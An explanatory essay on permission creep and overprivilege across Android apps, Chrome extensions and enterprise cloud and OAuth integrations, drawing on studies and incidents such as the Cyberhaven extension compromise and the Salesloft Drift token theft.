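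Libraries can cause other problems. After Book and colleagues collected their sample, Google removed about 60,000 apps from its store. Almost 10% of the sample disappeared, compared with 41% of the apps containing a library from AirPush, a company that advertised through notifications and home-screen icons. The researchers did not know why Google had chosen these apps, and some developers may have withdrawn their own.

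### Developers who do not know what they need

Some of the developers Tahaei and colleagues interviewed could not tell similar permissions apart. For example, Android and iOS both distinguish permission to access location while an app is in use from permission to access it at all times. When developers were unsure which permission a feature needed, some requested all of them so that the app would not crash. Others copied code from the internet or from their own earlier projects, which can bring in permissions the new app doesn't need.

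Permissions accumulate over many releases because developers add the ones that are missing but leave unnecessary ones in place. If a permission is missing, the feature fails and the developer finds out during testing or from angry users. An unnecessary permission causes no error, so nothing prompts the developer to look for it. Without this difference, mistakes would not make permissions grow, because a confused developer might request too few as easily as too many.

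The interviews support this account of removal. The developers had several reasons for adding permissions but rarely removed any, and some feared that removing one would crash a working app. In the second test's terms, they did not know R and assumed it was high. Volunteer developers may be just as reluctant to change working code.

If developers keep permissions mainly because they don't know which ones are unnecessary, telling them should lead them to remove some. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google, 2019) found that developers removed at least one permission from 59% of apps after a warning, though some would have done so anyway. But lack of information cannot explain the trend in advertising libraries, because their makers knew what they were collecting. MobClix even advertised its access to contacts, calendars and text messages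 as a reason to buy from it.

### Users who approve and seldom revoke

Users influence both tests. L is large if they refuse requests or leave, and B is large if they reward apps that give up access. In the survey by Tahaei and colleagues, 18.4% said they had granted permissions because they wanted the screen to go away, and 57.9% said they had never removed a permission they had granted. Among all respondents, 27% saw no need to remove any, 10% were comfortable with what they had granted, and 8% did not know how to remove them. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 57.9% as the share who didn't know how.

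Still, two-thirds of respondents said they would think twice about an app that requested too many permissions, and 42.1% said they had removed at least one. People may overstate their caution in a survey, but the lower demand that Kummer and Schulte measured also suggests that users are cautious. Developers can lose users when they ask for permissions, as at least one browser extension maker has found.

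The loss seems to depend on how well established an app is. Kummer and Schulte found no link between sensitive permissions and lower demand among apps with more than 75,000 installations, or among apps with an easily accessible privacy policy. People may trust a familiar product, or find it harder to replace. If L is close to zero for popular apps, their developers have less reason to avoid adding permissions, which may help explain why popular apps were more likely to add them. Popular apps may also offer more functions, as Taylor and Martinovic pointed out.

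Android reduces L further when it automatically grants another permission from an approved group, because no prompt appears that could drive users away. A user who revokes a permission also gives the developer little reason to remove it, since the app loses access only on that person's phone and the permission stays in the manifest for everyone else. Users' habits therefore give developers little reason to avoid adding permissions or to remove them, but they do not explain why a developer wants a permission in the first place.

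### Whether growth reflects what users want

The most favorable explanation for permission creep is that apps gain access because people want them to do more. Kummer and Schulte provide some support for this. Before they adjusted for other differences between apps, those with sensitive permissions had higher demand. Apps with more of the harmless permissions had higher demand even after the adjustment, as one would expect if permissions often come with functions that users like. For example, a user who wants the recipe app's supermarket offers may be glad that it can find the nearest store.

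This explanation partly overlaps with the commercial one, because a popular feature also makes money. They differ on whether developers add permissions mainly for F, which users share in, or for D, which they may not. The clearest test is to compare free and paid versions with the same functions. If features were the only cause, both versions would have the same permissions, and if data were the only cause, the paid version would have few or none. The results fall between these predictions. Most paid versions keep all the free version's dangerous permissions, but where closely matched versions differ, the free one nearly always has more.

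A change in the value of data provides another test. If advertisers began to pay less for location, developers who had wanted it for advertising should request it less often, while map and weather apps should request it as often as before. The fall in location use among advertising libraries may be an example, but only if a lower price for location data caused it.

Researchers can also check what else a release adds along with a new permission. A visible feature that needs the permission is evidence that the developer was responding to user demand, while a new advertising library with no visible feature is evidence that the developer wanted data. This test can't separate the two motives when a developer has both, for instance when it adds a weather forecast partly to obtain location data. Kummer and Schulte acknowledge that they could not detect unnecessary permissions that developers introduced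 alongside a new feature.

Feature deletions are more informative about why permissions are or aren't removed. If apps held only the access that users wanted, a developer who deleted a feature would also remove its permission in the same release or soon afterward. Demand for the feature could not explain a permission that stayed for years. Studying this would require tracking individual features as well as permission lists.

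Comparing commercial apps with free software that nobody sells would separate the commercial motive from the difficulty of removal. If the free software carries no advertising, D is zero but W, R and O are not. Slower permission growth in the free apps would support the commercial explanation only if they gained features at a similar rate to commercial ones.

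## Consent at update and advance requests in browser extensions

If an update to a Chrome extension requires more access than the user has approved, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Android, by contrast, grants additional permissions without asking if they belong to a group the user has already approved. Chrome's rule discourages developers from adding permissions later, but it also gives them a reason to request broad access from the start. It has no effect when a developer or new owner finds another use for access the extension already has.

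### What happens when an update asks for more

Chrome updates extensions automatically. Chromium's documentation describes how the browser checks each new version:

1. Chrome looks up the extension's granted permissions, meaning everything the user has ever approved for it and not revoked.
2. It compares the warnings attached to those permissions with the warnings for what the new version requires. A warning is the sentence that tells users what a permission allows.
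3. If the new version produces no new warning, the extension keeps running and the user sees nothing.
4. If there is a new warning, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on.

The effect of adding a permission depends on its type. Users must accept every required permission to install an extension, and adding one in an update can trigger a prompt. Adding an optional permission never disables the extension, because the extension must still request it while running. According to Google, the temporary activeTab permission takes effect when the user invokes the extension, for example by clicking its icon, and produces no warning at installation.

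| Change in an update | Does Chrome disable the extension? |
|---|---|
| It requires a permission with a warning the user has not accepted | Yes, until the user agrees |
| It requires a permission that has no warning, such as storing data | No |
| It requires access to one Google site when the user has already allowed all Google sites | No |
| It lists a new optional permission | No, but the extension must ask before using it |
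| It restores a permission that the user granted to an earlier version | No |
| It uses existing access for a new purpose | No |

The treatment of restored permissions makes removing one less risky for developers, though it looks like a loophole. A developer who gives up a permission can take it back later without asking the users who once approved it, and so has little reason to keep it just in case. Only people who installed the extension while the permission was missing will see a prompt.

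Chrome can also disable an extension over a trivial change. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, a post on a developers' forum, Idrees (2025) complained that this had happened after an update that requested no new permissions. Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team replied that the update had added access to "localhost", an address that refers to the user's own computer and that developers commonly use for testing. Idrees feared that one small bug fix could disable the extension for thousands of people.

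### A prompt that cost one developer 50,000 users

Samuel Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an extension for a web app that needs to open two pop-up windows, one of which Chrome was blocking. The permission that would let Maddock allow both also covered a site's access to cookies, location, the microphone and the camera, and Chrome's warning listed all of these. When he added it as a required permission, Chrome disabled the extension for existing users, and he lost 50,000 of them in a few days.

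About 700 people uninstalled the extension on an average day. If "a few days" means four, he would normally have lost about 2,800 users, so the prompt multiplied his losses by roughly 18. He doesn't give the total number of users, so the share he lost is unknown.

Maddock thought that most of these people had probably not used the extension for some time but had left it installed. The way the store counts users makes this plausible. The store's support staff told Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, that user numbers are counts of the copies of Chrome that have the extension installed and have contacted Google's update servers in the past seven days. Someone who browses every day but never opens the extension therefore still counts as a user. Maddock may have lost far fewer than 50,000 people who would have missed his product because of the prompt.

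The developer considered his use of the permission harmless, but the platform's rule led him to reverse the change within days. He made the permission optional, so that the extension would ask for access only when it needed it. Google took 12 hours to approve the new version, and he kept losing users in the meantime.

### Why a developer might ask early

People who aren't paying attention can click through a permission prompt at installation to get the extension they want. When an update prompts them for a new permission, they have to act to keep the extension, and the developer loses them if they do nothing. A developer may therefore lose more users by requesting a permission in an update than by requesting it at installation.

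Suppose N people will install an extension before its developer can finish a planned feature. A share *a* of them would refuse to install it if the feature's permission were already on the list, and a share *b* would leave if the permission arrived in an update. The chance that the developer ever builds the feature is *r*. Asking early costs *aN* users, while waiting costs *rbN* on average, so asking early is cheaper when

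a < rb

Suppose 100,000 people would install an extension before a possible new feature arrives. If requesting the feature's permission at installation loses 2% of them, requesting it at update loses 10%, and there is an even chance of building the feature, the developer can expect to lose 2,000 users by asking early and 5,000 by waiting. People who install after the feature arrives see the same warning either way. If the developer never builds the feature, the early request keeps deterring new users without any benefit, which weakens the case for asking early.

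Chrome's way of combining warnings can reduce *a* to zero. Dunk, replying to Lobanov (2025) in *Extension new permissions*, explained that Chrome shows no prompt for a permission if the user has already consented to a broader one. A developer who needs a broad permission can therefore add the narrower ones it covers without triggering another prompt.

Optional permissions instead reduce what a developer loses by waiting to ask. A user who refuses one goes without a feature but keeps the extension, so *b* falls close to zero and the developer gains little by asking early. Google's *Permission warnings* recommends using them where possible to avoid alarming users. They suit features that users choose to start, like Maddock's pop-ups, but are less convenient for features that should work from installation. Maddock accepted that his change would add friction.

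When extension developers request permissions early, as some Android developers did by requesting extra permissions in their first releases, the permission count stays flat even though the scope may already be wide.

### Unused permissions in the Chrome Web Store

In *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022) looked for surplus access in 136,018 browser extensions downloaded in December 2019. They compared each extension's permissions with its code, much as Felt and colleagues had done with Android apps, and classed it as overprivileged if it had even one unused permission. The abstract reports that 39.8% of extensions complied with least privilege, but the paper's detailed count is 55,548, or 40.8%. By that count, the other 59.2% had at least one permission they did not seem to use.

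We would expect this if developers often requested permissions before they needed them. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suggest a motive, which is that users see no new alert when an update starts using a permission they have already approved. But they had no evidence about what developers intended, and confusion probably explains much of the surplus. About 70% of the extensions they flagged had an unused permission called "tabs". The name suggests that an extension needs it to work with browser tabs, but more than 80 tab functions and events are available without it. An extension needs the permission only to see details such as a tab's address or title.

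Confusion is a weaker explanation for other permissions. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, the small files that websites use to remember a visitor, 12,174 did not use it. The unused permissions could be advance requests, leftovers from deleted features or copies from another project. Following the same extensions through later releases, as Calciati and colleagues did with Android apps, would show how many of these permissions were later used.

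The test could also wrongly fail or wrongly pass an extension. It counted optional permissions, which a user may never have granted, and it could miss calls to browser functions in code that the developer had disguised or that the extension generated while running. But it automatically passed any extension that requested access only to websites, even one that could read every page on the web.

The *Program Policies* for Google's extension store tell developers to request the narrowest permissions that will work, and forbid them to "future proof" an extension with permissions for "services or features that have not yet been implemented". According to its *User Data FAQ*, Google began enforcing the minimum-permission requirement on October 15, 2019, two months before Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues collected their sample. When they downloaded the store's extensions again six months later, little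 had changed. The number with an unused tabs permission had fallen from 56,463 to 56,364, and the number with unused access to cookies from 12,174 to 11,352.

Those figures show that the rule had not eliminated existing unused permissions by mid-2020. If Google enforces the rule mainly when developers submit a new version, it will be slow to reach old extensions, and Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of the extensions in the store had never been updated. The figures don't show how well the rule has worked on extensions submitted since then, and newer studies don't fill that gap because they measured broad access rather than unused access.

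### Wide access that extensions do use

An extension can use every permission it holds and still have very broad access. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found that about 35% of extensions in both the Chrome and Firefox stores requested access to all websites, or to all HTTP or all HTTPS sites. Among extensions with permission to handle cookies, 54.8% could access every cookie in the browser.

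Popular extensions tend to have more access. Palant, who writes about the security of browser extensions, found that 19.1% of the extensions surveyed requested access to all websites, compared with 33.7% of those with at least 10,000 users. The 19.1% is lower than the figure in the 2024 study, perhaps because the two surveys searched different parts of the manifest. In *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (2021), Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all websites.

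Palant has a simpler explanation than advance requests, which is that useful extensions need wide access. An ad blocker that worked on only a handful of websites would attract few users. In Palant's experience, the store's rule against unnecessary permissions works, and the one clear violation Palant recalled was an extension that came with a browser instead of through a store. This seems to contradict the 59.2% that Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues reported, but someone reviewing an extension for risks may not care about an unnecessary tabs permission if the extension can already read every page.

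The activeTab permission was meant to make much of this access unnecessary. Palant points out that it works well when the user starts an action, such as taking a screenshot, but not when the extension has to act on its own. An ad blocker, for example, must remove ads before the user clicks its icon. In Palant's survey, 19.5% of all extensions used activeTab, and the share was only slightly higher, at 22%, among popular ones.

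If Palant is right, the developers of most wide-ranging extensions are not trying to avoid a later prompt, but requesting broad access at the start has that effect anyway. A spelling checker that starts with access to every website can later read webmail, shopping sites and company documents without another warning, because the first one covered them all. The store's policies limit what a developer may add by requiring each extension to have a single, narrow purpose, but Google has to enforce that limit through review because Chrome's comparison of warnings cannot enforce it.

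An extension that lists more website patterns in its manifest can have less access than one that lists fewer. Hsu and colleagues found that a quarter of malware-containing extensions listed at least 198 patterns, while three-quarters of the apparently harmless ones listed no more than one. Yet the most common entry among the apparently harmless extensions covered all websites. Malicious developers more often listed many separate Google addresses, possibly because Google examines requests for all websites more closely.

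### New purposes and new owners

An extension's purpose can change without a change of owner. Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that offers to protect users' privacy online. Koi, a security company, reported that from July 2025 the extension collected users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services, and that the data was shared with third parties for marketing analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* dates the change to version 5.5.0, released on July 9. Koi found the same capability in seven other extensions from the publisher. The eight extensions together had more than 8 million users.

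CyberInsider's *Free VPN Chrome extensions with 8 million downloads log AI chats* reports that people who had installed the extensions before July had no chance to consent, because the new code arrived in an automatic update. No prompt appeared, so the collection must have fitted within warnings they had already accepted. The publisher's privacy policy did describe its data practices, and its store page advertised "AI protection" as a feature. The publisher had not responded to CyberInsider by the time the article came out. If Koi's account is correct, this is large-scale function creep without any permission creep that users could have noticed.

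Outsiders can also take over an extension. On December 24, 2024, an attacker used an employee's credentials to get into the Chrome Web Store account of Cyberhaven, a data security company, and published a malicious version of its extension. According to the company's account, *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024), the malicious code was active for about 25 hours in browsers that updated automatically during that time. It could have stolen cookies and logged-in sessions for certain websites, and the attacker seemed to be targeting accounts for social media advertising and AI services.

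Consultants at Booz Allen Hamilton later confirmed that the code could potentially reach user data through the extension's own permissions, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025). They also identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users, that the same campaign may have compromised. Cyberhaven's accounts mention no permission prompt. The case is weak evidence about developers' incentives, since the company was itself a victim. But it shows that users who approve an extension's access are relying on whoever controls its store account, and that control can change suddenly.

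A sale has the same effect and costs little. CyberScoop reported that John Tuckner, founder of the extension security company Secure Annex, bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50 and paid a $5 fee to transfer it to himself. He used it to redirect traffic as a demonstration, and said users have no way of knowing when an extension changes owners.

QuickLens, an extension with about 7,000 users, changed owners in early February 2026. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that users received a malicious update on February 17. The store had given QuickLens its "Featured" badge, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that the original developer's other extensions carried the badge too.

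The QuickLens update also expanded the extension's permissions, so it is not a pure case of function creep. Accounts of what users saw are hard to reconcile. Heal Security names two new permissions, both for handling web traffic, and describes an ordinary permission prompt that most people would accept. But Google's *Permissions list* shows no warning for one of them, and Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues observed that Chrome did not warn users about the other. Under Chromium's stated rule for prompts, those two permissions alone should not have produced one.

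Under Google's policies, a developer who sells the business may pass on user data only with the user's explicit prior consent. This protects data the seller has already collected, but it doesn't make Chrome ask users whether they trust the buyer with the extension's access after the sale.

Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass found in *Two Heads are Better Than One* that malicious extensions change their names and their developers' names more often than other extensions do. A browser could in principle ask for consent again when an extension's developer changes, as Chrome now does when an update triggers a new permission warning. But many such changes would be harmless, and an honest buyer of an extension would lose some of the users they had paid for with each prompt.

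### What Manifest V3 changed

Manifest V3 is the current version of the format in which extensions declare their components and permissions. Google released it in November 2020 to improve security, privacy and performance. By September 2025, 76.8% of the extensions in the store used it (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues, 2025, *It's not Easy*).

The most relevant change in Manifest V3 is that extensions can no longer download code and other resources from elsewhere, so everything they run must be in the package the developer submits to the store. A developer who wants to use existing access for a new purpose will more often have to publish an update, which gives Google a chance to examine it. This helps only if the review finds the problem. Rosenzweig and colleagues identified 68 malicious extensions, with more than 13 million users in total, that had passed the store's checks.

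*Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) tested the new format more directly by converting known malicious extensions from the previous version to V3 and running them. With an extra declaration in the manifest, 290 of the extensions, or 56%, could still function. The new format therefore blocked many of them, but an attacker willing to adapt them could keep more than half working.

Under Manifest V3, users can grant or revoke host permissions at will, so most browsers treat them as optional, according to Mozilla's *host_permissions*. Chrome already let people restrict an extension to the current site or to when they click on it. Google has since tested a menu that lets an extension without access to a page request it from the toolbar (*Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu*). Users can narrow an extension's access with these controls after installation, which re-consent does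 not allow, but they have to take the initiative, and most of the phone users surveyed by Tahaei and colleagues had never done so.

Manifest V3 did not change the rule for updates. In *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, a developer named Flo (2023) asked whether Chrome would make allowances for extensions moving to the new format, and worried about how many users they would lose in the change. Dunk answered that V3 had no special logic and that Chrome would, as before, disable an extension if it added a permission with a warning the user had not seen.

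The new format also doesn't establish whether an extension needs what it requests. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues called the format a promising step, but noted that an extension for changing a page's background color could still collect the user's browsing history and share it.

### What re-consent can restrain

Re-consent prevents an extension from silently gaining access beyond the warnings its user has accepted. It works even for users who don't understand the warning, because the extension stays off unless they act. Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 people and found that users knew little about what extensions can technically do, and mostly knew about the helpful features of the ones they used.

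This is evidence against a strong form of the premise that nothing outside the vendor stops access from growing. Chrome applies the rule to every developer in its store, and in Maddock's case it led to the removal of an added permission without a reviewer judging whether he needed it. How often this happens is unknown, because the permission record doesn't show when developers drop a planned permission for fear of losing users.

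Requiring consent at update protects users most when an extension starts with narrow access. If an extension can read only one website, adding a second will trigger a prompt. An extension that can already read every website may never trigger another prompt for access to pages. Re-consent is therefore less effective at reducing broad access, which many of the most popular extensions already had when their users installed them.

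New uses of existing access need a different kind of rule, and Google recently wrote one. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced that from August 1, 2026, extensions may collect only data strictly necessary for their disclosed purpose, and developers must tell users if their data practices change after installation. Under this rule, an update like Urban VPN's would require a notice even if it added no permission. But while Chrome can automatically compare an extension's permission warnings before and after an update, someone has to discover that the extension has begun to use the same access differently.

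## Access that enterprise software is granted and rarely loses

Each user has to approve a Chrome extension's request for more access. In a company, one administrator can approve an application for every employee, and the approval stands until someone withdraws it. Researchers and vendors have found a great deal of unneeded access in company systems, but nearly all of them measured it at a single moment, which can't show whether the same applications gain access from release to release. The best evidence on that covers seven months in one app store.

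### One approval for a whole company

Outside applications can request more than 300 OAuth permissions in Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook, Word and Teams. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes three types. A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can reach. An application permission works without a signed-in user and can cover the whole organization, so it typically requires an administrator's consent. A resource-specific permission covers one item, such as a particular team or chat. A permission's name often shows how far it extends. For example, User.Read lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, while User.Read.All lets it read everyone's.

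Suppose a company of 400 people starts using an online scheduling service.

| Step | What the service can do | Permissions | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One salesperson tries it | Read that person's profile and calendar | User.Read and Calendars.Read, delegated | The salesperson, and the administrator if company policy requires approval |
| 2. The company buys it for all staff | Read the profile and calendar of anyone who signs in | The same, approved for everyone | The administrator |
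| 3. The vendor adds automatic booking | Create, change and delete those people's meetings | Adds Calendars.ReadWrite, delegated | The administrator |
| 4. The vendor adds overnight rescheduling | Change every calendar in the company and read every profile | Adds Calendars.ReadWrite and User.Read.All as application permissions | The administrator |
| 5. The company moves to another service | The same as in step 4 | Unchanged | The administrator, if anyone mentions it |

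Steps 2 to 4 are permission creep, and each has a sensible reason. Step 5 is overprivilege even though the service's permissions haven't grown, because the company no longer needs it to have any access. Individual employees have no say after step 1, and by step 4 the service can rewrite the calendar of someone who has never opened the service.

An app developer might lose 2% of users at a prompt, whereas this vendor keeps or loses all 400 together, which should make it careful about asking. But the administrator has reasons to approve. Colleagues already rely on the service, a refusal at step 3 would withhold a feature that the sales department may have requested, and approval causes no trouble that anyone will notice that week.

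Administrators may also have little information on which to base their decisions. Longo and colleagues installed the same Wikipedia app from three of Microsoft's channels, and only Teams showed any information about the app's permissions. They found more than 8,000 applications but could obtain both a description and a permission list for only 1,069, partly because many automated installations failed. In mid-2025 Microsoft began requiring administrators, by default, to approve outside applications that users could previously connect themselves. This closes the route in step 1 but gives administrators more decisions to make.

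Much company software signs in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Microsoft uses the term workload identities for the broader category, which also covers virtual machines and scripts. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) counted 209 million accounts across its customers' clouds, of which 174 million were workload identities. An integration can outlive the project that needed it. A company can close an employee's account on the day they leave, but a program has no leaving date, and people may gradually stop using it without telling anyone. Developers also sometimes write a program's credentials directly into other code, so an administrator who deletes an old account may break something unexpected.

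### How much access goes unused

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two figures often used to show how far companies are from least privilege: cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were overprivileged. Both figures match their original sources, but neither measures how permissions grow over time, and each depends heavily on how the researchers counted.

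The 1% figure comes from a blog post by Microsoft (2023) that summarizes its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report is based on more than 500 risk assessments of customers' accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Over half of the identities were "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource. The clouds had more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who used 400 of them would have used only 1%. An unused permission may also be necessary, such as the right to restore a backup after a failure. Microsoft was selling a product that finds and removes unused permissions, and companies that undergo a risk assessment may not be typical.

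Other security companies found somewhat higher use of granted permissions. Dark Reading reported that Permiso, a cloud security company, put the share used at 5.3% across all users and roles in 2022. Products that check a customer's cloud for security problems used 11% of the permissions customers had granted them.

The GitHub figure of 99.8% has a simpler explanation, which is that developers left a default setting alone. GitHub hosts software projects and runs workflows for them, which are automated tasks such as testing each change to the code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) classed a workflow as overprivileged if it could change the project's code as well as read it. GitHub gave every workflow that ability by default, and only 0.2% of them contained a setting to alter it. GitLab, a competitor, did not let workflows change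 the code by default.

The figure probably also overstates how much of this access was unnecessary. Koishybayev and colleagues collected projects in which workflows were likely to modify the project, so some of the workflows they counted must have needed write access. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) examined what each job, or part of a workflow, required and reached a lower figure, classing 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular projects as overprivileged. Developers may also have become more careful, since *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows in a different sample had no permission setting.

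Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analyzed the code of 789 public applications written for Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. By their count, 47.7% had more permissions than their code required, and the median application had nine and needed one. Most developers had written a single policy for all of an application's functions. In a task-management application, for example, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Another application had 126 grants for image recognition that no code used. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute such grants to integrations that developers had removed or never built.

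Unlimited access was much rarer in this sample than among Microsoft's customers. Only 10 of the 789 applications could perform every action on every Amazon service. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) likewise found that public configuration files very rarely grant all privileges. Developers who write permissions into code seem to grant unneeded permissions more often than unlimited access.

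Some software gets more access than it needs because the platform offers no narrower permission, as with the internet radio app that had to request access to the whole network. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications for Google Workspace, Google's suite for organizations. Most requested permission to read and change a whole resource, though their descriptions implied they needed only a small part of it. Notability, a note-taking app, requested extensive write access to Google Drive but needed to change only certain folders or file types.

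### Whether the same software gains access over time

These studies establish that overprivilege is common in enterprise software, but not that it grew over time.

*Who's Watching You Zoom?* is more useful here because its researchers followed the same workplace apps over time. They recorded the listings in Zoom's app store every week from December 2023 to December 2024, and compared permissions for the 2,484 apps present in both May and December 2024. Over those seven months, 95 apps gained permission to view more kinds of data and 87 gained permission to change more kinds. Some apps may be in both groups, so between 4% and 7% gained access, while only two lost any.

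Additions therefore outnumbered removals by far more than in Android apps, but very few apps changed. Some of the growth may also not be real. In 51 apps, the number of permissions to change data rose by exactly seven, the total number of such permissions in the study. These identical increases could reflect a change in how Zoom displayed permissions, and the researchers had to adjust their software for such changes during the year.

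New apps made a larger difference. Of the 409 that joined the store after May, 125 (31%) requested every permission to view data, compared with 25 of the apps already there. The paper gives those 25 as 4% of the total, but by its own counts the store had about 2,650 apps in May, so they were about 1%. Note-taking apps were the most likely to request everything, although one recording app, Gong, requested access only to meeting content. Apps in the store therefore had broader access overall, even though most existing apps kept the same permissions.

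Microsoft's reports on cloud permissions don't establish a trend, because they aren't directly comparable. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 2023 report put use at 1% and concluded that the gap between permissions granted and used had widened, but the 2024 report put use at 2%. The customers differed from year to year, and so did the number of permissions. That number rose from about 40,000 to 51,000 between the last two reports, so an administrator who held every permission and kept using the same 400 would have gone from 1% to 0.8%.

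That administrator gained access without anyone's approval. The same can happen to software whose developer uses a wildcard, a pattern that grants every action in a service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found wildcards for actions in 23% of the applications they studied. Because the pattern matches names, it also covers any action that Amazon adds to the service later. Customers who use a ready-made policy can likewise gain access when the cloud provider changes it. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally changed a policy meant to show only information about stored files so that it also allowed reading the files. An application can also become overprivileged without gaining any permissions, if the provider divides a broad permission into narrower ones and the developer keeps the broad one.

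*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes cloud policies as likely to deteriorate as an organization changes, because administrators rarely remove unused permissions. This is plausible, but confirming it would take repeated measurements of the same systems. For now, the evidence that enterprise software normally gains access over its releases is weak. The narrower claim that it seldom loses access has better support, since almost none of the Zoom apps lost any and many cloud accounts hold permissions they don't use.

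### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Standing access remains valid whether or not anyone is using it. It may do a company no harm for years, until someone breaks into the vendor that holds it. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems. Many customers had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records.

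According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later obtained customers' tokens. They used the tokens to take data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but it did not mention stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) noted. Google publicly warned of the thefts on August 26 and said the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Salesforce itself.

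Drift's other connections were also exposed. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that the attackers opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on August 9. In an August 28 update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, and that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were. The true total probably lies between those figures. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* names Google, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among those affected. The last three sell security products, so expertise in the field was evidently not enough to protect them.

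Customers' passwords did not protect them, because the stolen tokens worked without a password. What each customer could lose depended on what Drift was allowed to read. The theft is evidence that standing access carries risk even when a company has good reason to grant it, as it does when a sales chatbot uses sales records. It does not show that Drift had too many permissions or had gained any. A customer in the position of step 5, with a connection left over from an abandoned project, would have run the same risk for no benefit.

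The companies involved ended the access quickly once they knew about it. Google revoked the affected tokens and switched off Drift's connection to Workspace, and Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's store.

### Reviews, removal and expiry

In a periodic access review, a company lists who and what has access to its systems and asks a manager or administrator to confirm or withdraw each grant. Parkinson and colleagues write that organizations review the permissions their AI agents rely on "periodically, if at all". When reviews do happen, approving everything is often easiest.

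One reason enterprise software rarely loses access is the number of permissions someone would have to review. The university where Longo and colleagues obtained part of their data had 285 outside applications connected to Microsoft 365. If each held six permissions, a full review would require 1,710 decisions, many of them about software the reviewer has never used.

The company benefits when unused access is removed, but the reviewer also takes the blame if a removal breaks something. Suppose 40 old integrations appear to be abandoned, and the reviewer is 95% sure about each one. If the judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is still in use is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If the reviewer withdraws access from all 40, something will probably break, and the reviewer will have to explain it to a colleague. Approving them all leaves the company exposed, but probably nothing will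 happen before the next review.

It is hard to establish how often reviewers approve without looking. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, but those users were in the middle of a task, and many of the approvals may have been correct.

Companies can reduce the work with software that compares the permissions each account has with those it has used, and proposes removing the rest. Microsoft reports that the share of inactive workload identities fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023 and gives its own product some of the credit. But according to its 2023 report, the 80% was double the 2021 share. The share therefore doubled and then halved within two years, which may reflect changes in the customers surveyed more than any cleanup. Customers who had used the product since 2022 improved by 21 points on Microsoft's own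 risk index, but without a comparison group, this doesn't show how much the product contributed.

To test whether removing permissions breaks software, Yeboah-Duako and Datta reduced the permissions of several applications to what the code seemed to need and ran 31 functions before and after. Deployment problems prevented some of the tests, and several functions had not worked beforehand. Of the remaining two dozen or so, only one failed because it had lost a permission it needed. At that rate, the risk to any single function is small, but an application with ten functions has a considerable chance that at least one will fail.

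Expiring credentials limit how long a thief has access, but not what the thief can do with it. GitHub, for example, gives each job a temporary token that stops working when the job ends, but the next job receives a new token with the same permissions. Moazen and colleagues built a system that also narrows the permissions, by allowing each step in a job only what that step requires. In tests on 42 overprivileged jobs, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it, and steps took 7.9% longer on average.

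Expiring OAuth tokens may limit access less than it seems to, because a service can renew them with refresh tokens, which the attackers in the Drift case also took. To end forgotten access, the approval itself would have to expire unless someone at the company renewed it. Chrome does something similar when it disables an extension whose user ignores a new warning. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts (2021)* recommends automatic review and revocation for outside apps, which would work in a similar way. Renewals could become as routine as reviews, but an integration that nobody remembered would at least lose its access.

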